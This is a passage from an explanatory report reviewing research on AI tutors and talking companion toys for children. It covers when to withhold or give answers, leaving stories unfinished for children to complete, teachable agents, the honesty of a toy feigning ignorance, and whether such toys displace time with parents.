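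In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked the people with the assistant how they had used it. Most, 61%, had mainly asked for answers, and they got 65% of the final questions right. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification got 76% right, and the 12% who said they hadn't used it got 89%. All these groups had done about equally well beforehand, but people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for hints may have cared more about the problems. They did about as well as the people who had never had an assistant, who got 77%, so asking for hints was associated with avoiding a loss, much as the tutor's hints had been in Turkey.

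Glessmer objects that the participants were paid the same however well they did, so they had good reason to hurry once the help disappeared. She also doubts that the effect outlasts the session, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell, because they tested people immediately. The first objection matters less for children than it might seem, since a child finishing a worksheet so they can go out and play isn't trying to learn either.

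Other adults have learned more with an unrestricted chatbot. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 US undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Half the sessions allowed AI. Students from those sessions scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on an unaided test straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later.

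Contractor and Reyes used chat records to classify 61% of the chatbot users in this experiment as working with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain things, and only 9% as having it do the work. The few who had it write for them handed in better essays on the day but had no advantage in the unaided essay a week later. A direct explanation can evidently help an adult who still has to apply it. But the results may differ after a longer gap. Barcaui, in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, gave 120 undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had studied with or without ChatGPT, and those who had used ChatGPT remembered less.

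In one experiment, university students learned about as much from an AI that gave full answers as from one that gave hints. *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (Technical University of Munich, 2026) compared 275 students who did a programming task with a tutor that withheld full solutions, with ChatGPT, or with ordinary web resources. Both AI groups wrote better programs, but all three groups did about equally well on tests of understanding. Only the hint-giving tutor increased students' interest in the work for its own sake. That might matter over a term, but this experiment covered a single task, whereas the chess players had 12 weeks to form a bad habit.

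*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026), by the makers of another university tutor, proposes a more careful test. It would compare students who have no tutor, a tutor that withholds answers, or a version that explains them, then test them two weeks later without the tutor. The same comparison would be right for children too.

### When nobody assigns the AI

Experiments with an assigned tutor don't show what pupils do with AI at home. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for signs of this use in ten years of records from ALEKS, a maths platform widely used in the United States. They compared word problems, which a pupil can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points on a graph, which were much harder to give to one. If pupils began using chatbots to finish their work, the time they spent on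 word problems should have fallen after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while the time they spent on graph problems should have stayed the same.

That happened among older pupils. Over the following eleven quarters, the time spent on word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by 31% in high school, 27% in college courses and 9% in middle school. There was no detectable change in Grade 5, where pupils are 10 or 11. When college entrants took a supervised placement test, their speed on the two kinds of problem didn't diverge, so they hadn't simply become quicker at word problems.

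Rismanchian and colleagues also examined how well college entrants remembered the maths. In supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems, though the true fall could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. A 25% fall in the odds would lower a 60% chance of a correct answer to about 53%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students had a chatbot open. The researchers didn't observe anyone using AI, and the people whose study time fell weren't the same people who took the memory test.

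A study of 26,811 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12 followed individual pupils before and after they said they had started using AI (Fortune, 2026). According to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*, their homework marks rose by 18% within six months and their exam marks fell by 20%. Pupils who used AI did as well in exams as their classmates if they spent as long on homework. The pupils chose when to start, so other changes, such as a loss of interest in school, could have happened at the same time.

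The two studies seem to disagree about age, perhaps because they cover different groups. In the American records the youngest pupils hardly changed, while in China younger pupils lost more than older ones (24% against 17%). The American figures cover everyone on the platform, including many ten-year-olds who probably had no chatbot, while the Chinese figures cover pupils who had started using one. Younger pupils may be protected mainly because they lack access. An AI toy would remove that protection, but the Chinese results may not apply to toys, because even the youngest pupils in that study were about 12 and children rarely use a toy for homework.

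### Tutors that did raise scores

Some tutors that ask questions and hold back the answer have produced gains in schools. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the maths platform Eedi report a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform gave either a fixed written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. LearnLM had instructions to question pupils until they found their own mistake, and a person checked every LearnLM message before the pupil saw it.

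The most useful result comes from the first question of the next unit, which pupils answered before getting any help with it. Those who had chatted with LearnLM got it right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those with a human tutor and 56.2% for those with the written hint. The advantage over human tutors is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, but the advantage over written hints is much more certain. However, a conversation differs from a written hint in many ways, so the result doesn't show that holding back the answer caused the improvement.

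The human supervisors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages with hardly a change. When they edited a message, the most common reason, in 44% of the edits, was to change the pace before pupils became exasperated. LearnLM tended to ask pupils who had the right answer how they had got it. One tutor described the usual reaction as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" The questioning therefore worked partly because supervisors knew when to stop it, and a toy in a child's bedroom has no supervisor to do this.

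Two larger trials tested AI tutors without such close supervision. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 junior secondary pupils in Sierra Leone, whose teachers used Google's Guided Learning in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. The pupils' results improved by 0.26 standard deviations compared with ordinary lessons. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2025) describes the tool as guiding pupils with questions and step-by-step support instead of direct answers. In England, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found a gain of 0.33 standard deviations over usual revision among teenagers preparing for GCSE science, but 31% never took the final test, and more dropped out of the comparison group. Both trials suggest that an AI tutor can be worth having, but neither compared the tutor with a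 version of itself that gave direct answers.

The largest comparison of AI and human tutors, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), involved only adults, mostly aged 18 to 23. The 2,383 participants took a portion of the GRE, a US admissions test for graduate school, then spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and took a new version. People with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or nearly two more correct answers out of 27. Overall, their gains matched those of people with human tutors, though the evidence wasn't strong enough to call the gains equal on the verbal part alone.

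Northcutt and colleagues point out that nobody in the study spent the hour only doing practice questions, so some or all of the benefit could have come from practising. They also scored the conversations for features that teaching researchers recommend, such as asking for explanations and letting the student try first. Some of the AI tutors with poor scores still produced gains as large as a human tutor's. In the maths sessions, people improved more when they got more practice problems right. That is only a correlation, but it fits the chess result, in which the group that practised more also learned more.

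### What preschoolers do when nobody explains

Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial with children under six, and there is little evidence even for primary school. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* mentions one study in which a chatbot with adaptive hints improved primary pupils' work on word problems, and calls it promising but too little to generalise from. Preschoolers' requests are also different, because a four-year-old who asks why worms come out in the rain came up with the question, while the Turkish pupils wanted the answer to a problem that a teacher had set.

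Adults may withhold an answer hoping that the unanswered question will keep a child curious. In *Preschoolers' Search for Explanatory Information Within Adult–Child Conversation*, Brandy Frazier, Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman (2009) studied how children react to the replies they get. They first searched recordings of six children, aged two to four, talking at home with the people around them. They looked for "how" and "why" questions and noted how each child reacted to the reply. Then, in a laboratory, they showed 42 children aged three to five surprising things that would prompt questions, and an adult replied with either a real explanation or something that explained nothing.

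In both studies, children who got an explanation tended to agree or ask a further question, while those who didn't were more likely to repeat the original question or offer their own explanation. Frazier and colleagues concluded that preschoolers who ask why want to know the reason, and aren't just trying to keep the conversation going.

These findings mostly count against the idea that withholding answers feeds curiosity. Children who got no explanation did stay interested, but many of them repeated their question, while children who got an explanation more often asked a new one. If a child asks about worms, the answer "Because the ground gets very wet" may well lead to "Can worms swim?" The best evidence for withholding is that some children came up with their own explanations, which is the kind of thinking a companion should encourage. But Frazier and colleagues recorded only what children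 said next. They didn't test whether the children's own explanations were any good, or what the children remembered later.

Older children can respond to a bad explanation by looking for a better one. In 2019 Candice Mills and colleagues gave 81 children aged seven to ten a tablet app with questions about 12 animals. Some of the explanations described how something worked, and others were circular, such as that an animal is fast because it can run quickly. The children asked for more information more often after the circular ones. So a gap in an explanation can increase curiosity at that age, at least when a child can fill it with a single tap, which a toy that kept refusing to answer would not allow.

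Neither experiment tested hints, which differ from evasive replies. A hint such as "What do you think the ground is like under there when it rains?" gives the child something to work with, but a three-year-old may still hear it as another adult failing to answer. If the child repeats the original question, the hint probably didn't work, and the companion should explain. It can then ask the child to use the explanation, for instance by guessing where the worms will go when the sun comes out. This leaves the child some thinking to do without treating a sincere question as a test.

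### When to just say it

The companion should answer some questions immediately. If a child asks whether the red berries on a bush are safe to eat, it should say not to eat them and to fetch an adult. The same goes for questions about medicines, sockets and deep water, because the harm from a wrong guess would far outweigh any benefit of practice. A lost or frightened child also needs comfort and a person before any practice in reasoning.

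Holding back the answer is also pointless when the child can't work it out from anything he or she knows. A child can't deduce that a long-necked dinosaur is called Diplodocus, what the French word for "dog" is, or which day the bins go out. The companion should simply give the answer, and the next day it could ask whether the child remembers it.

When a child could solve a problem, whether to keep holding back the answer depends on how many attempts have failed and whether they are getting closer. A child who tries 11, then 12, for 8 + 5 is probably counting and has slipped by one, so another try makes sense. A child who says 4, then 50, needs to be shown how to do it. In the chess experiment, revealing the move did little harm when the position was far beyond the player. No study here establishes how many attempts a companion should allow before giving the answer, and for a tired four-year-old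 one may be enough.

The last exception depends on what the child is trying to do. Suppose a seven-year-old writing a story asks how to spell "rhinoceros". If the companion makes her sound it out, she may switch to an animal that is easier to spell, or forget what the rhinoceros was about to do. The story is the harder and more valuable work, so the companion should spell the word. If she asked during spelling homework, it should respond differently. A child working out how many buses a school trip needs may just want to know what 7 × 8 is, and getting the answer lets the child think about what to do with the people left over. A companion often can't tell which kind of help is needed, but it can ask what the child is working on.

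These exceptions are judgements, and the trials don't test them individually. Together they cover a large share of what young children ask a talking toy. A companion that withheld answers by default would probably be wrong to do so in most of its conversations with a three-year-old. Withholding suits a narrower case, in which the child knows enough to work out the answer, has time to do it, and is working on a skill they wouldn't practise if they were given the answer.

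### Children who wait for the hints to run out

A tutor that gives more help after each failure, and eventually shows the answer, can teach pupils to fail quickly to get it. In 2004 Ryan Baker and colleagues observed US middle-school pupils using a maths tutor. Some clicked through the hints until the answer appeared, or entered one number after another until the program accepted one, which the researchers called *gaming the system*. Pupils who often did this learned substantially less than pupils who never did but had started with similar knowledge. Gaming was more strongly associated with poor learning than chatting or doing nothing was.

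A talking toy would be easier to game than a program with a hint button. If the toy always gives the answer after the third "I don't know", a five-year-old only has to say it three times, and can learn to do so without meaning to trick the toy.

Refusing to reveal the answer would stop this, but it would also hurt children who are really stuck and those who, like Hazel with her algebra program, ask constantly and still learn. Older children can also go elsewhere, and a ten-year-old with a phone can get the answer from another chatbot in seconds. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* describes a plan to measure how much obstruction students will put up with before they abandon a tutor like this.

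How a child uses an answer after seeing it may matter more than how the child got it. In 2008 Benjamin Shih, Koedinger and Richard Scheines studied high-school pupils who had clicked through to a geometry tutor's final hint, which gives the answer. Pupils who then paused for longer, apparently to treat the hint as a worked example and explain the step to themselves, tended to learn more.

Knowledge at Wharton suggests making learners wait about 30 seconds for a hint, or limiting the number of hints in a session. Half a minute is reasonable for a teenager playing chess but too long for a four-year-old. With a young child, it would be better to give the answer and follow it with another question. If the child says "I don't know" to 8 + 5 three times, the companion could explain that 8 and 2 make 10, and 3 more make 13, and then ask about 8 + 6. This gives a child who was stuck a method to copy,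 while still leaving a sum to do if the child was only waiting for the answer.

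## When does it help to leave something unfinished?

*Deliberate non-completion* means leaving a story, sentence, plan or demonstration unfinished so that the child can finish it, perhaps by inventing something, predicting what comes next, explaining it or teaching it. For example, when a five-year-old is making up a story, an AI companion might add, "Then they heard a noise under the bed," and stop. The companion isn't holding back the one correct answer, as it would be when giving a hint about 8 + 5, because nobody has decided yet what made the noise.

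The difference matters most when the child replies. If the companion has withheld an answer, it eventually has to check whether the child found it. But if it has invited the child to make something up, checking would spoil the game, so when the child says the noise was a tractor, the companion should accept that.

### A demonstration that stops early

In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues gave 85 children aged four to six an unfamiliar toy made of coloured pipes. It had four hidden functions: a tube that squeaked, a light, a musical pad and a mirror. An experimenter introduced the toy in one of four ways.

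- In the taught group, she said she would show the child how her toy worked, made it squeak, and said, "This is how my toy works!"
- In the interrupted group, she began the same way but broke off after the squeak, saying she had forgotten to write something down.
- In the accidental group, she said she had just found the toy, and made it squeak as if by accident.
- In the last group, she held up the toy and looked at it but demonstrated nothing.

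She then invited every child to figure out how the toy worked, and left them to play.

| Group | Playing time | Kinds of action tried | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 119 seconds | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted | 180 seconds | 5.3 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accidental | 133 seconds | 5.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 seconds | 6.2 | – | 1.15 |

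The taught children explored least, and Bonawitz and colleagues think this was a sensible response to the lesson. A helpful adult who knows a toy well would normally show everything interesting about it. If she shows only that it squeaks, there is probably nothing else to find. If she stops partway through, she might have been about to show more.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that the toy only squeaks and that it also has a light. If the toy only squeaks, a helpful teacher will always show just the squeak. If it also has a light, she might stop at the squeak one time in ten. After the lesson, the child should put the chance of a light at

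(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

An accidental squeak is equally likely with either toy, so it leaves the chance of a light at 50%.

The main statistical test compared the taught group with the other three combined, so it couldn't show that interruption by itself made a difference. A later experiment in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (Zsoldos and Király, 2025) is more helpful here. It tested 148 Hungarian children of the same ages with a different four-function toy. Children found an average of 0.72 of the other functions after a full demonstration and 1.34 after an interrupted one, almost exactly the same as in 2011. This time, children in every group played for about the same length of time.

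Zsoldos and Király also let some children explore until they found a function. The adult then took the toy back briefly and said either "Super! This is how this toy can be played with!" or just "Super." Children who heard the full version went on to find an average of 1.09 of the other functions, and those who heard only "Super" found 1.03. The teaching sentence did no clear harm when it followed the child's own discovery. The comparison slightly favors exploration, because the researchers replaced ten children who couldn't find a function or were reluctant to look for one.

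A companion shouldn't copy the interruption, since the experimenter's errand was made up. When a child opens a box of magnets, the companion could say, "Here's one thing they do. Turn this one round and it pushes the other away," and stop. If the child asks what else they do, it could reply that there is more to find and offer to help if the child gets stuck. Neither experiment tested those words, but wording seems to matter. The review *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity for Cumulative Culture* describes research in which children copied pointless steps more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than after "this is how she always does it".

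A full demonstration is still better when there is one right way to do something, such as fastening a bicycle helmet. In both experiments, the taught children spent more of their time on what the adult had shown them, which is what a parent wants when teaching a child to fasten a helmet.

### Pauses and questions in shared stories

Parents reading to small children often stop before a word the child knows, as in "and the wolf huffed, and he…". *Dialogic reading* turns this habit into a method. *StoryPal* (He, Gastón-Panthaki et al., 2025) describes it as asking questions, getting children to describe scenes and characters, and encouraging them to connect the story to their own lives. In 1988 Grover Whitehurst and colleagues taught the method to half of about 30 families with two-year-olds. A month later, the children in those families were at least six months ahead of the others on tests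 of spoken language, although the other parents had read aloud about as often. The children took these tests without the storybooks, so the gain was in what they could do unaided.

Ying Xu and colleagues tested whether a machine can ask the questions. In *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children’s story comprehension via enhancing engagement* (Xu, Aubele and Vigil, 2022), 117 children aged three to six listened to a picture book about three bears who break their mother's seashell and sail off to find another. Either a smart speaker or an adult read the story, with or without asking nine questions during it. Some questions were easy, such as what the bears had broken, while others required children to infer or summarize.

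| Reader | Questions? | Comprehension score, out of 23 | Share of five-second intervals with child's talk about the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart speaker | Yes | 11.6 | 13% |
| Smart speaker | No | 8.7 | 3% |
| Adult | Yes | 11.2 | 18% |
| Adult | No | 9.9 | 9% |

After adjusting for factors such as age and vocabulary, the researchers found that questions raised comprehension by about half a standard deviation. It made no clear difference whether the speaker or the adult asked them. But the adult had to follow the speaker's script and avoid extending the conversation, so the comparison leaves out much of what a parent would do.

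It also matters whether the reply fits what the child said. In *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Children's Science Learning from Television Shows*, Xu, He and colleagues showed two episodes of the cartoon *Elinor Wonders Why* to 246 children with an average age of six. In one version, Elinor asked about ten questions per episode, and a speech program chose replies to suit the child's answers. In another, she asked the same questions but gave a generic reply after a fixed pause. In the third, she asked no questions.

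In one episode, Elinor asks how the characters made their cardboard car go faster. If a child says the characters painted it, Elinor lists the changes they tried (the colour, a cupholder and the shape) and asks which one worked. If the child says nothing, she says she is curious what the child thinks. If the child still doesn't answer, she explains and the story moves on.

On a test with different questions, children scored 28.4 out of 45 after the responsive version, 26.9 after the generic one and 25.1 after the one without questions. The difference between the responsive and generic versions was small and only just distinguishable from chance. With each new question, the odds that a child would answer rose by 5% in the responsive version and fell very slightly in the generic one, so children seem to notice when replies don't take account of what they say.

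Questions can also replace some explanation. In *Pedagogical questions promote causal learning in preschoolers* (2020), Daubert, Yu and colleagues read 72 preschoolers storybooks about how feelings can affect the body. Children whose books had questions in place of some of the teaching remembered more of the relevant details and understood the idea better.

Xu's experiments provide some of the most direct evidence about what talking devices can do for children aged three to seven, but most of the questions in them had right answers. A child who says that the bears broke a seashell is recalling the plot rather than inventing it. Of the experiments Xu and colleagues describe, the closest to testing invention used a robot that prompted children to think about who was in their story, where it happened and what the characters did. The children told more complex stories, but a person was secretly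 operating the robot.

### Who invented the crab?

Suppose a five-year-old climbs onto the sofa and says that it is a submarine, and that they are going to look for Grandad's hat, which has fallen into the sea.

One toy replies, "Aye aye, Captain Coral! Welcome aboard the Silver Whale! Look, Oswald the octopus is wearing the hat! He'll swap it for a song. La la la! Hooray, we've got it back, and we're home in time for tea."

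Another toy says, "Down we go in the submarine. Wait, something's knocking on the outside," and stops. After a while the child decides it's a crab. The crab wants to come in, but it has to take its shoes off first. Then the child notices one of the shoes is Grandad's hat.

| | The toy finishes the story | The toy adds one complication and stops |
|---|---|---|
| Child's ideas | The submarine, the lost hat | The submarine, the lost hat, the crab, its wish to come in, the rule about shoes, the hat on its foot |
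| Toy's ideas | The captain's name, the submarine's name, the octopus, the octopus's name, the hat on its head, the swap for a song, the ending | The knocking |
| Child's share | 2 of 9 | 6 of 7 |

The child's lines here are invented too, so the count can't show what real children would do. But a researcher could score recordings of real play the same way, listing each new character, name, event and rule and noting who came up with it. Repeating the child's idea wouldn't add to the toy's total, so the toy can show that it has understood without taking over. Even if the child came up with a large share of the new material, that wouldn't prove the toy had helped. To test that, the researcher would have to see what the child invents later without the toy.

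"Something's knocking" is a useful complication because the child has to respond to it but can choose almost anything as the visitor. If the AI companion said "A crab is knocking", it would make the most interesting decision for the child. Asking "What happens next?" would leave everything open, which is harder for a child who has run out of ideas. The child should also be able to resolve the complication right away, so it shouldn't be a cliffhanger meant to bring them back tomorrow.

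After leaving a gap for the child to fill, the toy has to stay quiet. Figueiredo (2025), in *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids*, notes that young children naturally pause in the middle of a sentence and that devices often start speaking when they do. If the toy waits only a second before adding its own idea, the child has little chance to fill the gap.

*Designing Child-Friendly AI Interfaces* (Kurian, 2025) recommends a similar style of play, in which the child improvises and the system "riffs back". The recommendation is based on an analysis of 52 Disney films and on developmental theory, but Kurian hasn't tested it with children.

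### A companion that needs help

A companion can also leave a job unfinished by asking the child for help. A *teachable agent* is a program that a learner instructs, usually through a cartoon character. In 2009 Catherine Chase and colleagues had US eighth-graders, aged about 13, build diagrams of cause and effect in a program with such a character. They all used the same software, but some believed they were teaching the character and others believed it represented them. Those who thought they were teaching spent longer on activities such as reading, and learned more, which Chase and colleagues called the *protégé effect*. Lower-achieving pupils benefited most.

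One possible reason is that teaching someone makes mistakes easier to face. In a second study, with fifth-graders, children who were teaching a character were more likely to acknowledge errors and look for their causes. When the diagram was wrong, the character was the one who failed the question, so the child could work out why without feeling stupid.

Ogan, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012), in *"Oh, dear Stacy!" Social Interaction, Elaboration, and Learning with Teachable Agents*, listened to 12 pupils, about to enter grades 7 to 10, as they taught algebra to a character called Stacy. If a pupil shows Stacy that the next step in 3x = 6 is to divide by 3, the program may form the rule that it should always divide by the first number. If it then tries to divide 2x + 3 = 5 by 2, the pupil can reject the step, and the program narrows its rule. Stacy also asks, "Why should I do this problem?"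 One pupil replied that Stacy had got it wrong, and said they wanted to see what Stacy hadn't understood.

The pupils' scores improved, although there was no comparison group. Those who spoke to Stacy as "you", or teased the character with remarks like "You got lucky Stacy", tended to learn more than those who gave long explanations about "she" or "it". This finding is tentative because there were only 12 pupils. When Stacy made mistakes, pupils tended to stop talking to the character and start talking about it, so a child may stop teaching a companion that is always confused.

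The best-known evidence from younger children is a small field experiment by Fumihide Tanaka and Shizuko Matsuzoe, published in 2012. At an English school in Japan, children aged three to six taught English verbs to a small humanoid robot, sometimes by moving its arms through the action. The children spontaneously looked after the robot, and teaching it seemed to help them learn the verbs. Other researchers have since had primary school children correct a robot's bad handwriting. Ogan and colleagues cite research in which children who tutored others learned more when their pupils struggled, but the struggling pupils learned less. A robot pupil has an advantage over a classmate here, because its struggles don't set back another child's learning.

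The companion should make only mistakes the child can catch. Suppose a toy bear is laying the table and says, "One plate for you, one for me, one for Grandma. That's four!" A child who counts well will enjoy correcting it and may explain how to count the plates, but one who is still learning to count may learn that three plates make four.

Researchers disagree about whether a companion should play this part. Kurian favours a humble "sidekick" that learns by trial and error. In *Conversational Agents and Children*, Kennington, Fails and colleagues (2023) want a web-search agent for children to come across as an adult teacher, and they cite a study in which children aged 9 to 11 didn't want such an agent to be a peer. Both could be right, because a child looking for reliable facts needs something different from a child who wants to be captain of a submarine. A toy that does both jobs becomes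 a problem when the child can't tell which one it is doing.

### Helping a child to ask

The companion can also leave the question to the child. In 2022 Rania Abdelghani, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues reported an experiment with 51 primary school pupils, aged about nine to eleven, who used either a neutral program or one that prompted them to ask questions. The second program offered clues, such as a question word and a related idea, but the child had to form the question. After a passage about whales, for instance, a program might offer "How…?" and "breath", and the child might ask how a whale sleeps without drowning.

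Children who had the clues asked more and better questions, explored for longer and learned more. In a later experiment with 75 children aged nine and ten, Abdelghani and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 write the clues. These worked about as well as clues written by people. Clues that could lead to several questions seemed more useful than clues that pointed to a single one.

The children in these experiments could already read. Preschoolers usually ask plenty of questions unprompted, so a companion for a four-year-old needs to avoid discouraging questions more than it needs to teach the child to ask them. After answering a question about worms, it could say, "There's something odd about how they breathe," and wait. If the child doesn't ask, it can let the subject drop.

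### Is it honest to pretend not to know?

Stacy really could not do some of the steps it asked about, because the program had no rule for them. A language model that can solve equations can work out how many plates are on the table. If it says "I don't know", it is pretending, and a four-year-old may take it literally.

Believing the bear's pretence could affect a child outside the game. A child who thinks the bear can't count to three might not trust it about a hot pan, and one who thinks it is really lost might worry about it at bedtime. Companies may also be tempted to make the pretence more convincing. In an experiment described by Ogan and colleagues, people taught a virtual character from a script. Those who believed a person was controlling it learned more than those who believed it was a computer, even though it responded identically.

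One possible solution is for the toy to say, "In this story I don't know the way," which makes not knowing part of the game. This might still motivate a child to help, since Chase's pupils worked harder for a character in a school computer program even though they had little reason to think it was a real child. But those pupils were at least ten, and nobody seems to have tested this wording with preschoolers. A researcher could ask each child after the game whether the bear *really* doesn't know the way. If many say that it doesn't, the wording has failed. If a child asks the toy the same question, it should stop pretending and say, "I do know. I'm pretending, so you can be the guide."

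A companion often doesn't need to pretend when it asks what the child is about to draw or what the submarine will find, because only the child knows. In dialogic reading, adults ask similar questions to help a child connect a story to real life, such as "Have you ever lost something in the water?" But questions about real life can also draw out details about the family, so a toy that stores conversations would do better to ask about the submarine.

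### When an invitation becomes a quiz

Nine questions in a 15-minute story is one every 100 seconds. That may be fine for a picture book, but asking a child in the middle of a game what colour the crab is, how many legs it has and how it feels turns the game into a test. In the storybook experiment, questions got children talking but didn't make them smile, laugh or show other signs of enjoyment more often. Xu and colleagues suggest that the lack of added enjoyment may be partly due to the speaker's matter-of-fact replies, which told children whether they were right.

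Prepared questions make this worse. Dakuo Wang, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, says that most story-reading products ask pre-generated questions that don't come close to real human interaction. Designers can also pursue the wrong goal. Figueiredo compared two ways of instructing a language model in 1,200 simulated conversations with children, and counted more, deeper and more varied questions as an improvement. That might make sense for homework help, but in pretend play a toy could score well by interrupting constantly.

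A statement is often a better invitation than a question, because the child can ignore "Something's knocking" without failing to answer. When the child is already inventing, the companion doesn't need to leave a gap for them to fill, and it shouldn't judge what they come up with. If the child says the crab is the captain's brother, the companion can join in with "Then he'd better have the top bunk." Replying "Good idea!" would treat the game as an exercise.

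### Children who need more to go on

Some children can't make use of a gap left for them to fill. *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues) studied 148 children from less well-off families in Beijing, with an average age of nearly six. The chatbot supported them about as well as a human partner did, but comprehension improved for the children who already had stronger language skills. Earlier research on reading with adults is mixed. Xu and colleagues cite one meta-analysis in which children at risk of language problems gained less from dialogic reading, and another in which language skill made hardly any difference among typically developing children.

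If a child doesn't respond, the companion can leave less for the child to fill in, as Elinor does by offering choices. If the child doesn't say who is knocking, the toy could ask whether it's a fish or a person. If the child still says nothing, the toy could say it's a fish who has lost his glasses, and let the child say where they might be. The toy may need to supply most of the story many times before a shy child, or one who finds pretending difficult, adds anything. A child who asks for a bedtime story may just want to hear the whole thing. The companion should tell it, because children also need to hear finished stories to learn how stories end.

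## Could a good AI companion still crowd out people?

A child who asks an AI companion for a bedtime story might otherwise have asked a parent. The parent's story may well be worse, but the child would have spent ten minutes with someone who knows what happened at nursery that day. Losing this time with people is the most serious objection to AI companions, because it applies even to one that gives good hints, leaves gaps in stories for the child to fill and stays quiet when it should. A child could learn a lot from such a companion and still be worse off if it took time they would have spent with parents, siblings and friends, or if they confided in it instead of in them.

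Whether a good AI companion crowds out people depends on what it replaces. A girl loses little by spending half an hour with a talking bear instead of watching cartoons, but she loses more if she would otherwise have spent that time arguing with her brother about who gets to be the dog in their game.

When a child confides in a toy instead of a parent, it can matter even if the conversation is short. A boy might take ten seconds to tell a toy that someone at nursery bites him, but if he then feels no need to tell his mother, nobody will speak to the nursery. University of Cambridge researchers who filmed children with the soft robot Gabbo worry about this, and add that a toy can misread a child's feelings, so the child may get no comfort from the toy or from an adult.

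### What is in a parent's reply?

A baby points at a dog and squeals. Her father looks where she is pointing and says, "Yes, a dog!", and she squeals again. Harvard's Center on the Developing Child calls this *serve and return*. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships*, describe such exchanges as critical to development and say they build language, curiosity and control of emotions.

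A talking toy can also respond to a child, but Roche, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues (2025), in *Policy guardrails needed as babies around the world begin to interact*, point out that it lacks parts of human interaction, including touch, smell and the slightly irregular timing of conversation. Grindal, in *With AI, children risk learning to be human from a machine*, expects engineers to narrow this gap by fixing the long pauses and stiff voices that now help preschoolers tell a machine from a person.

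Even with better timing, the toy would have no needs of its own. A tired father may misunderstand his daughter, snap at her, then apologise and try again. In the Brookings webinar *Raising Young Children in an AI World* (2026), Dana Suskind calls this mismatch and repair, and argues that it teaches children that a relationship can survive a quarrel. The psychologist Edward Tronick found that mothers and babies are often out of step even in happy play, and usually recover within seconds. Nobody knows how many of these repairs a child could miss without harm.

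The clearest evidence that children need responsive people comes from Romania, where tens of thousands of young children grew up in orphanages with almost no responsive care. Roche and colleagues cite research comparing children who moved to foster families with children who stayed. But a child with an attentive family and a talking bear loses at most a few hours of responsive care a week, and the Romanian research can't show whether such a small loss matters.

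### What do children learn from a quarrel?

Kathy Hirsh-Pasek told the Brookings audience about a child who runs out at break wanting the swing, but another child gets there first. The child has to wait, bargain or find something else to do. Grindal adds that most children under five assume that others see and feel as they do, and that a few minutes of sharing toys with another toddler corrects this. By four, children who have practised can say what they want, propose a compromise and keep the game going.

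In Children and Screens' *AI Companions and Kids* (2025), the developmental psychologist Anne Maheux lists skills that a companion may give children little chance to practise. They include settling conflicts, because companions tend to agree, and looking after people, because a machine needs nothing from a child. Children do look after AI toys, however. Shah and Murphy-Reuter describe two children, aged five and six, who tied a bow round the ear of their AI toy and tucked it into a doll's bed. They would have done the same for a silent doll, which has no needs either. Unlike a doll, though, an AI toy competes with a brother as someone to talk to.

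Suskind expects companies to try programming toys to disagree, but fears that they will get it wrong because researchers understand so little about which kinds of friction help. Quarrels with other children also have consequences that programmed ones lack. If a boy never gives way over a swing, the other children may stop playing with him, but the toy will still play with him the next day.

Grindal's most vivid comparison is with a 1930s experiment in which Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised their baby son Donald alongside a young chimpanzee called Gua. They stopped after nine months because Donald had begun to behave like a chimpanzee. The experiment illustrates how small children copy whoever they live with, but one boy and one chimpanzee provide very little evidence about machines.

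### Do devices reduce talk at home?

The best evidence on toys and family talk is older than language models. In a study published online in 2015, Anna Sosa recorded 26 parents at home with babies aged 10 to 16 months. The parents spoke about 40 words a minute when they played with electronic toys, 56 with traditional toys such as blocks and 67 with books. Parents apparently let the electronic toys talk in their place. Those toys played fixed sounds, so parents might talk even less around a toy that converses, or they might join in the conversation.

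Interruptions can also keep a child from learning from a parent. In 2017 Jessa Reed, Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff asked 38 mothers to teach their two-year-olds two new words, and phoned each mother during one of the lessons. The children learned the word from the uninterrupted lesson but not the word from the interrupted one. A toy that talks while a parent is explaining something could disrupt learning in the same way, although the experiment tested only phone calls.

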